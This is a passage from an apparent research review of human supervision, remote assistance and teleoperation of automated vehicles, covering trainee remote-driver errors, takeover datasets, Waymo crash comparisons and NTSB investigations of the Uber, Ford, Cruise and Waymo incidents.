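These studies also did not measure how long an operator who joins in the middle of an event needs to understand it, a figure that staffing calculations still lack. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor substitute, because those drivers were already sitting in the car and knew which road they were on. A remote assistant may be looking at an intersection in a city they have never visited.

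Headsets might help operators by letting them look around naturally. Researchers have compared them with ordinary monitors in real test drives since at least 2018, but it is unclear whether they help operators understand an unfamiliar scene sooner. A headset cannot let operators feel the vehicle brake, and it may cause nausea if the picture lags behind their head movements. The remote driving company Vay uses three ordinary screens.

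### Mistakes on real streets

The most detailed evidence on remote drivers' mistakes comes from Vay's training drives in Las Vegas. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers 25 trainees who drove 14,292 kilometers (8,880 miles) on public roads with a safety driver in the car. The safety driver intervened 183 times because of the trainee's driving, or about once every 78 kilometers. These were field observations, not a controlled experiment. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyzes the causes of these interventions in more detail.

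| Trainee's mistake | Share of interventions | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Responded too late to other road users or obstacles | 37.7% | Two-thirds at intersections; 61% below 6 mph |
| Began to leave the lane | 22.4% | 78% to the left; often in slow turns |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 19.1% | Mostly in the first 200 km of remote driving |
| Misjudged a light turning red | 7.7% | 64% above 19 mph |
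| Other | 13.1% | Varied |

Drivers who braked late had usually seen the sign or signal. Trainees with under 200 kilometers of experience called it out in 25 of their 27 cases, but then braked too weakly or too late. When Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 of Vay's drivers, 11 of them named braking as a challenge. The station shows the forces on the car as numbers and gives some resistance in the steering wheel, but drivers still had to learn to stop without feeling the car slow down. One said it was hard to work out the brake pressure near a stop "while trying not to harsh brake".

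Trainees improved with experience, mostly within the first 400 kilometers. Those with under 200 kilometers of experience reacted to a sign but braked too late about once every 165 kilometers, compared with once every 1,270 kilometers for those with more experience. Lane departures in slow turns fell even more, from one every 197 kilometers to one every 5,080.

Some of the fall may be due to selection, since only 16 of the 25 trainees contributed data beyond 500 kilometers. If weaker drivers left the program or had not yet driven that far, the remaining group would have looked better even if nobody had improved. But the fall is large, and it fits what the drivers said about learning when to begin braking.

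Trainees made many of their mistakes below 6 mph, where drivers have to turn, give way and judge small gaps. The papers do not give the distance driven at each speed, so these results do not show that slow driving is riskier per mile. A rule such as Tesla's 10 mph cap makes a remote driver's errors less violent, but the trainees' mistakes show that it may not make them rare.

It is uncertain how dangerous the mistakes were, because nobody can know what would have happened if the safety driver had waited. Hans (who works for Vay) and Adamy classified only two of the 183 as having a significant chance of damaging the car. In the largest category, with 104 cases, another road user would at most have had to react, without an emergency maneuver. The papers exclude technical failures, so they measure the drivers' performance and not the reliability of the whole service. They have no comparison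 group of new drivers in the same cars on the same streets, so they cannot show how much worse remote driving is than ordinary driving. The roads had speed limits of at most 35 mph, and trainees drove only in daylight and dry weather.

### One person and several vehicles

A remote assistant might help several cars at once. *Introducing ROADS* tested this with 23 people who had never operated a vehicle remotely. One to four simulated cars approached road works at the same time, and participants had two minutes to guide them all through.

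Each participant tried three ways of guiding the car: choosing one of up to three paths it proposed, clicking a series of waypoints, and drawing a path by dragging the mouse. The car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions in all three.

| | Choosing a path | Clicking waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability out of 100 (higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
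| Fewest inputs needed per car at normal zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Choosing a path was clearly the best method. It also left cars waiting the least and kept them closest to the middle of their lanes. On the study's scale, lower scores mean that people liked a method more, so the "lower satisfaction" reported in the paper's abstract is a favorable result.

More cars made the job harder with every method. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two and 9.5 with four, and participants left more requests unresolved. The increase was steepest when they had to draw paths for four cars. Steering quality suffered less. Each car's average deviation from its lane was 17% greater with two cars than with one, and 25% greater with four. Participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, which suggests that an operator busy with one car might overlook another that needs help more urgently.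 One participant wanted the display to switch automatically to the most urgent case.

The conditions favored the operators because the researchers left out latency and every request concerned the same kind of road works, so participants never had to switch from a construction site to a police officer's hand signals. However, the participants were novices, and some asked for features that the program already had. Trained staff would probably do better. The two-minute limit was generous for choosing a path but tight for drawing several.

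These results are consistent with Bogg and Birrell's finding about people monitoring five vehicles, because here every car needed help at once. The ROADS researchers had already found in pilot tests that four simultaneous requests were highly demanding.

### Comparing forms of help

Brecht and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich asked eight experts to compare six forms of remote operation. The experts watched simulated videos of five problems and ranked the six forms for each, but did not use any of the forms themselves. Three of the eight worked for companies that offer remote operation, and most of the others were researchers in the field.

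Two of the forms use a steering wheel and pedals. In direct control, the car follows the operator's commands, while in shared control its software can override a command that would cause a collision. In the other four, the operator draws a path, clicks waypoints, chooses among proposed paths, or corrects what the software perceives, for example by confirming that an apparent obstacle isn't there. The table gives the experts' rankings, where 1 is best and some forms tie.

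| | False obstacle in bad weather | Unmapped construction site | Parked car mistaken for crossing traffic | Parked car to pass over a solid line | Left turn across busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Drawing a path | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Clicking waypoints | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Choosing a path | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
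| Correcting perception | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The best form of help depends on what the software got wrong. If a car has stopped for an obstacle that doesn't exist, the operator only has to remove the obstacle from the car's picture of the road. Shared control does worst here because the software may still brake for the false obstacle. Correcting perception helps little when a car detects the traffic correctly but cannot decide when to turn, and half of the experts thought it could not solve that problem at all.

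It is less clear which method works best at construction sites. Hans and Walter argued that remote driving suits them better than remote assistance. The Munich experts ranked shared control first, but clicking waypoints second and direct control only fourth.

Across all the problems, the experts preferred shared control, with choosing a path and correcting perception tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend providing all three. They assumed that direct control and drawn paths had no automatic collision avoidance, which probably explains much of their low ranking. A company could add collision avoidance to either. Earlier experiments cited in the paper support the preference for shared control, which reduced collisions compared with direct control.

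The experts also judged that an operator's mistake would cause the least risk when the operator chooses among paths, because the operator does less. That is plausible if every proposed path is safe, but less convincing if the car has misunderstood the scene, because it may then propose only bad paths. The ROADS experiment has the same weakness, since it was based on the assumption that a car could always work out possible paths and lacked only the permission or confidence to take one. This assumption favors the method that performed best.

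### The yes-or-no questions that robotaxis ask

Robotaxis often need only a short answer from an assistant, such as which lane is closed. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) comes closest to testing this kind of help. Its touchscreen prototype has 175 screens and lets an operator give short commands, such as "Bypass from Left", while the car drives itself. Fourteen experienced remote operators tried it in three situations: a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic, and obstacles blocking the road.

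The prototype stepped through prepared images, so the study could assess how usable and acceptable operators found the design, but not whether their commands would have been safe in moving traffic. The design also relied on the car usually being able to identify why it was stuck and offer suitable commands. Wolf and colleagues describe a similar test by other researchers, in which 13 people used a clickable mock-up with recorded video. The participants reported low workload and found the design easy to use, but their situation awareness was only moderate.

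None of these experiments asked operators quick yes-or-no questions about real scenes and then checked the answers, so they don't show how often operators answer wrongly or how much more often they do so when they hurry. Robotaxi companies may have run such tests privately, but there is little public experimental evidence that a person improves the car's decision in services that rely on operators for brief confirmations.

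A useful test of remote agents would have to count separately how often they call a closed lane open and how often they call an open lane closed. If the lane is open in 980 of 1,000 requests, an agent who always clicks "yes" is right 98% of the time but wrong about every closed lane. Companies could run such a test by replaying old requests whose correct answers they now know, including enough closed lanes to show whether agents check the lane before answering.

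## Data from supervised and driverless vehicles on public roads

Drivers on public roads usually choose when to take over, whereas in a simulator the researcher decides when the automation fails. Drivers may take over because the car ahead is braking or because they need to take the next exit. Road data avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but researchers have to work out afterwards why each takeover happened, and they seldom see cases in which a driver should have taken over but did not.

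### Takeovers in Level 2 cars

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a public collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 driver assistance. Each takeover has a 20-second clip, centered on the moment the assistance switched off, with road video, pedal and steering signals, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Openpilot controlled the car in about a third of the clips, while in the rest the car's factory system was in control and the openpilot equipment only recorded.

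About 60% of these takeovers accompanied a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a light or sign, and had nothing to do with a failure. Wang and Zhou removed these and any unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting involved judgment, and when team members relabeled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

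In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began to do so before the system disengaged, with a median lead of 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake normally switches the assistance off, so the 65.6% figure mostly reflects the short delay between the pedal moving and the system reacting, rather than drivers noticing trouble well before the car did. The lead also can't be compared with the 2.72-second average takeover time from experiments, because many of these drivers acted without a takeover request to measure from.

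The table compares the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement with the lowest in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once, for at least a second, either the car had stopped gaining on the vehicle ahead or time to collision had returned to its earlier level.

| Takeovers | Number | Lower minimum afterwards | Resolved within 5 seconds (estimate) |
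|---|---|---|---|
| All with usable data before and after | 3,827 | 62.5% | 81.9% |
| Closing on a vehicle at disengagement | 2,031 | 78.5% | 75.5% |
| Closing, with the same vehicle ahead for 5 seconds | 994 | 78.4% | 78.0% |

It would be easy to conclude from the 78.5% that taking over is dangerous. But these drivers took over while the gap was already shrinking, and a shrinking gap does not stop shrinking the moment a foot touches the brake. Suppose a car is 30 meters behind a slower one and gaining on it at 5 m/s, so that time to collision is six seconds. If neither changes speed, that time falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, at more than

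c² / s

where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Here that is 25/30, or about 0.8 m/s², which is gentle braking. A driver who takes half a second to reach it has done nothing wrong, but time to collision will have dipped below six seconds and the takeover will count toward the 78.5%. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, which fits this explanation.

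Showing that takeovers cause danger requires knowing what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on, which Wang and Zhou state their data cannot establish. Another of their analyses suggests that drivers had reason to step in. They fitted a model of how people brake after a takeover, then used it to predict one second of human driving while the assistance was still on. Of 1,887 episodes in which the car was closing on another vehicle, 308 ended in disengagement within three seconds. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the model of human braking predicted. Accounting for this difference improved predictions of disengagement only modestly, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765.

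Only 142 (4%) of the 3,662 takeovers with the necessary data had a time to collision below two seconds. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most critical cases and found 97 in which a vehicle plainly visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. Some of these could be failures that the system did not recognize and so would not request a takeover for. However, the recordings do not show which vehicle the factory system selected to follow, so the fault may be in the logging.

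ADAS-TO contains no missed takeovers, because it has clips only of moments when the assistance switched off. If a driver should have intervened but was reading a message, there is no clip if the system coped alone or stayed on until the impact. Researchers therefore cannot use ADAS-TO to estimate p, the share of failures that the person catches, and the case for human supervision depends on p. Many of the drivers are also volunteers who fitted extra recording equipment to their cars and shared the results, and they probably know more about the limits of driver assistance than most owners.

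### Test drivers respond faster

Companies testing automated vehicles in California used to report disengagements to the state every year, and some of these reports included how long the test driver took to respond. In 2019, Favarò and colleagues analyzed 1,143 such cases from four manufacturers. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, the manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds.

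The overall average mostly reflects drivers at the companies with fast times, which must have contributed most of the cases, because weighting the four manufacturers equally would give an average of at least 1.40 seconds. The spread between companies is more informative. It may reflect training, but it could also reflect differences in the software, the roads or how each company timed its drivers.

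Liang and colleagues infer from the contrast with the 2.72-second average that real cars and simulators give different results, but the drivers differ too. A test driver is paid to watch the road, has been trained to take over, often knows which maneuvers the current software handles badly, and may already have their hands near the wheel. A Level 3 customer has bought the car to avoid having to watch the road. At 30 mph, a car travels 21 meters in the 1.6 seconds between the two averages, so an engineer who used test drivers' times to set a customer's time budget would make it far too short.

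Like requests for help, disengagements are a poor measure of safety, because a cautious company will report more of them. The mileage in the reports is also easy to misuse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles from the California reports, and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper advises caution in comparing this with the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incidents included near misses and came from several jurisdictions, while the miles were all Californian.

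### How Level 2 owners behave

Evidence on ordinary drivers comes largely from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a 2024 summary of two field studies, reports that researchers lent 29 volunteers a Volvo S90 with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks. The volunteers did other things more often with the system on than when driving unassisted, and in two of three groups this became more frequent over the month. Roy (2024) reported in *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* that the volunteers were distracted for 30% of the time they used the system.

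The companion study followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Drivers responded to nearly every warning, in about three seconds on average and usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. The high response rate doesn't show that the warnings kept drivers attentive, because a nudge shows only that the driver heard the warning, and people quickly learn how little they have to do to silence it.

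*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* explains that in Europe, new systems approved under UN Regulation No. 171 must detect whether the driver has looked away, as well as checking the hands. They do this from the driver's gaze, or from head position if gaze can't be determined. Many cars already on the road have older systems that rely on hand contact. The change should catch more drivers who are reading their phones, but it would not have caught the test-track drivers who hit an object while looking straight at it.

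American regulators have no equivalent rule, and the quality of driver monitoring varies. When IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems in March 2024, none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver, though *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that Ford's systems came very close. Two years later, after investigating crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which cannot write regulations, criticized the limits of driver monitoring and found deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its system (NTSB, 2026). Crash investigations test a system in ways that a rating with a covered camera lens can't.

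Distraction need not raise the crash rate if the automation prevents more crashes than inattentive drivers cause. A 2024 IIHS study of Nissan Rogues gives little reason to think that Level 2 automation prevents crashes, though it does not show that it causes them. Cars with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash avoidance technology, and 44% fewer lane departure crashes when they also had lane departure prevention. But the differences were just as large on slow roads, even though drivers seldom use the system there and its lane centering works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners, possibly better headlights, must explain at least part of the difference.

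More recent crash data are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving vehicles with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. Speeding and fatigue were also more common. Automation may well encourage distraction, but a crash in which the driver was watching a video while the car steered itself is also especially likely to make the news.

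A proper crash rate for Level 2 systems requires reliable counts of both crashes and miles driven with the system on, and the United States has neither. The NTSB complains in its March report that no federal rule requires these cars to record the relevant data and that manufacturers often do not know when one of their cars has crashed with the system engaged. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the board warns that such gaps limit the usefulness of the federal database of Level 2 crashes, which NHTSA runs. NHTSA's presentation on supervised Level 4 and 5 vehicles, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), offers descriptive statistics and expressly makes no safety claims.

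### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on driverless cars is much better, at least for Waymo. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, is by Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It covers 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

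| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% fewer | 80% to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78% to 100% |

Waymo estimates that its cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which implies about 80 crashes instead of about 440. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

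The study's main advance is that it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same hours as well as in the same places. Waymo's cars do a large share of their driving late at night, when human crash rates rise to several times the average. People who drove the same mix of places and hours as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers in general. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 69% to 75%, which is still large.

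However, the human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Just over half of the 359 avoided crashes fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when impaired driving is most common. The figures compare Waymo with the people actually on the road, and its advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller.

Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules then required companies to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. About 22% of the crashes met or might have met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate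 68% below that of human drivers on similar roads.

The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it was based on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. About half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of empty cars across all companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes where the car had an occupant, the figure was 44%. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

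On its website, Waymo has since extended the count to 271 million miles through June 2026 and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. No other robotaxi company publishes the mileage outsiders would need to make a similar comparison, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The record supports confidence in Waymo's service on city streets, but it doesn't justify the same confidence in a rival just because it also uses robotaxis.

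### Why a good record doesn't reveal what remote staff contribute

Those 127 million miles depended on the whole service, including the driving software, the remote agents, the crews who retrieve stranded cars and the managers who decide when to suspend service in a storm. No part of the fleet drove the same streets without remote assistance, so there is no baseline for measuring its effect.

The published crash counts don't show how the agents affected safety, because very different effects would produce the same counts. If the agents prevented 40 injury crashes and caused 5, the cars would have been in about 115 without them instead of 80, which is still 74% fewer than human drivers. If they prevented none and caused 5, the cars would have been in about 75 without them, or 83% fewer than human drivers, and the agents would have made the service slightly less safe.

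Injury crashes are also too rare to be a sensitive test of the agents' work. Waymo's cars in California recently made 4,900 remote assistance stops per million miles. The crash study implies about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, or roughly one for every 8,000 stops. If agents gave a wrong answer at 1% of the stops, they would give 49 wrong answers per million miles, and almost none of those would have to cause an injury. Most would leave a car stuck, send it the wrong way around some cones or make it break a traffic rule.

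It is hard to tell from federal crash data how remote operation affects crashes. Companies must state who was operating the vehicle, but Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car while Cruise entered "remote", although both used remote staff. The "remote" entry also doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues examined, 37% of crashes with a "remote" entry were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, compared with 17% of those with "none". All the "remote" crashes were Cruise's and all the "none" crashes were Waymo's, so the difference doesn't show that remote operators make crashes worse.

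Remote assistance might increase rear-end crashes, because a car may stop in a lane while it waits for an answer. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but 28 of the 64 Waymo cars were stationary just before the crash, and the federal data have no field to show whether any of them was waiting for a remote agent.

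The companies themselves write the accounts that might fill such gaps. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these accounts, and it identified only 7 of the 26 in which the location of the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the account, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

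Even the safety benefit of a supervisor inside the car is unknown. Supervised vehicles were involved in 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes that someone might have reported to the police. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so readers can't calculate a supervised crash rate to compare with the driverless one. The comparison would also need care because companies tend to use supervisors for new cities and new software.

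### The data that would answer the question

The table lists what researchers would need in order to judge remote assistance itself, and how much of it regulators hold.

| Data | What it would show | Who holds any of it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile, including those from moving cars | How often the service relies on people | California's Public Utilities Commission has counts of remote assistance stops, which leave out requests that a car settles on the move |
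| Response times, including the slowest | Whether answers come while they are still useful | California, from July 2028; its DMV already requires latency figures, which exclude the agent's thinking time |
| Error rates for each type of question | How often agents mislead the car | Apparently no regulator |
| Advice that the software refused | How many wrong answers the car catches, and how many right ones it rejects | Apparently no regulator |
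| Remote activity just before each crash | Whether late or wrong advice plays a part in crashes | NHTSA, if the company mentions it in the written account |
| Miles with a driver, a remote driver or neither | Crash rates under each arrangement | California collects some mileage; no federal rule requires it |

NHTSA could close the last two gaps by changing its forms. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies state who or what was driving immediately before the impact, with separate entries for remote driving and remote assistance. They also want monthly mileage for each location, separated into driverless and supervised miles.

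Error rates are harder to measure because someone has to decide what the right answer was. Reviewers could start with the requests in which the software and the agent disagreed, rather than examine every request. If they disagreed in 20 of every 1,000 requests and the agent was right in 14 of those, following the agent would improve 14 decisions and spoil 6. Reviewers could then check the advice the software refused to see how many of those 6 mistakes it stopped in time. Waymo says that its cars usually settle the question before the agent replies, so its logs may already contain both answers for most requests.

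## Investigations of crashes and violations involving human supervisors

Crash statistics seldom include what a supervisor did in the last few seconds before a crash, but investigators can often reconstruct it from video and vehicle logs. In the United States, the NTSB investigates causes and makes nonbinding recommendations, while NHTSA can press a company to issue a recall. NTSB final reports usually take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so the agency's accounts of two Waymo incidents from January 2026 are still preliminary.

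### Tempe, 2018

The Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, had a paid operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, the vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while traveling at 44 mph. Hampshire and colleagues used a slightly earlier detection time and a slightly lower speed.

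| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labeled her a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Labeled her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
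| 1.5 | Labeled her an unknown object partly in its lane; planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an imminent collision and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had not yet acted |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Turned the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

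Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software didn't alert her when the emergency began.

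An operator watching the road could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and the NTSB reached the same conclusion. Test drivers in California took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond. An operator who responded that quickly and braked at 6 m/s² would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. She is visible in the car's forward video only from about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. Even an operator who first saw her two seconds before impact could have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph.

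This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in the last three minutes before the crash. But when the system alerted her 19 minutes before the crash that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. That is about as fast as drivers respond to takeover requests in experiments, but she failed to monitor the road when nothing prompted her to. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which fits Bainbridge's warning about people who watch reliable machines.

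Uber's managers had much more time to act than the operator did. They had replaced two-person crews with a single operator and rarely reviewed the video they had of operators at work. They had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

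For the remote operations center that Hampshire and colleagues envisioned, having 5.6 seconds instead of six would cut the spare time from just over a second to about 0.7 seconds. A larger obstacle is that the software had no rule for requesting help when its object labels kept changing. A consistency check could have counted the changes and raised an alarm, but nobody has reported how often labels changed in the same way for harmless objects.

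After the crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles, and to evaluate those assessments. According to Koopman, the NTSB rated the government's response to both recommendations unacceptable.

### Two Ford crashes in 2024

The supervisors in the next two cases were ordinary owners or drivers without a test operator's training. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two nighttime crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system.

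In San Antonio on February 24, 2024, a Honda had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10. A Chevrolet swerved right to avoid it, but moments later the Ford behind the Chevrolet hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, two cars had stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Hyundai swerved around them, but the Ford behind it hit them at 72.4 mph, killing both drivers. Investigators found no record that the Ford or its driver braked or steered before impact in either crash.

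At 74.7 mph, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 184 meters to stop. At that speed, the Ford would have covered 184 meters in 5.5 seconds, and the Chevrolet may have hidden the Honda for part of that time. Steering around an obstacle takes less distance than stopping, and the drivers in front showed that it was possible in both cases.

The sequence resembles the one in the Swedish test-track experiment, but the drivers who crashed there were looking straight at the object. In San Antonio, the driver was distracted by the car's infotainment system and relied too much on BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was likely using a phone. These crashes are therefore much more informative about how driver monitoring can fail than about attentive drivers who trust the car too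 much.

Ford's system reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road. If such a system gave a warning after five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for half a second would spend 89% of the time looking away without ever triggering the warning. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in line with the road. Both problems are fixable, the first by adding up the time spent looking away over a longer period.

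Speed also mattered in the Philadelphia crash, because braking at 6 m/s² takes 87 meters from 72.4 mph but only 34 meters from 45 mph. In its summary of the case, the NTSB partly blames Ford for letting BlueCruise run at such a speed in a work zone. The cars' emergency braking could not be expected to make up for an inattentive driver, since it probably could not handle a stationary vehicle on a dark highway.

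### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained in a recall report the following month that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic would have been reasonable after a side impact. The car contacted Cruise's remote center automatically but did not wait for anyone there before it moved. At its top speed during the maneuver, it would have covered 20 feet in about two seconds. An agent who connected at the moment of impact would have had to realize almost at once that a person was under the car and send a command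 to stop.

The pull-over was meant to reduce risk. This is a problem for any safety case that relies on a minimal risk maneuver, because the maneuver's safety depends on how accurately the software has classified what just happened. Cruise changed its software to keep the car still after certain collisions. This gives a person time to assess the scene, but it also leaves some cars in traffic after minor collisions.

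California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

### Santa Monica, 2026

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph when she got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and crossed quickly behind a large SUV and in front of the Waymo car. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

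After the collision, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. No agent there could have prevented the collision. With the 300-millisecond round-trip delay typical of Waymo's American centers and a response time of 2.72 seconds, the car would have traveled 23 meters before a command reached it. In practice, a command would have taken longer because Waymo's agents don't watch cars that haven't requested help.

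The car's speed before braking mattered more than any human response. Software that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay needs 7.5 meters to stop from 17 mph, but only 3.2 meters from 10 mph. The limit at that point was 25 mph, though a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, which might have led a careful driver to slow down before any child appeared. Neither agency has yet said whether the car was going too fast.

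The agent was useful afterwards. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo car stayed where it was until a person became involved. However, Waymo has said that its cars should pull over after a collision even if no one confirms it, and the NTSB's account does not explain why this car didn't.

### School buses and a software fault

The longest-running investigation concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses but hit nobody. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a witness filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around such a bus as children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

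Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had software that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, when a car had stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The first known case occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus while its stop arm was still out.

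The failure was entirely in the software. The recall report mentions no remote agent, and the car apparently did not contact one. Its software had classified the bus correctly but made a wrong inference, so a detector of unfamiliar objects would not have helped.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It linked 12 citations to the fault and said the fault had caused no collisions.

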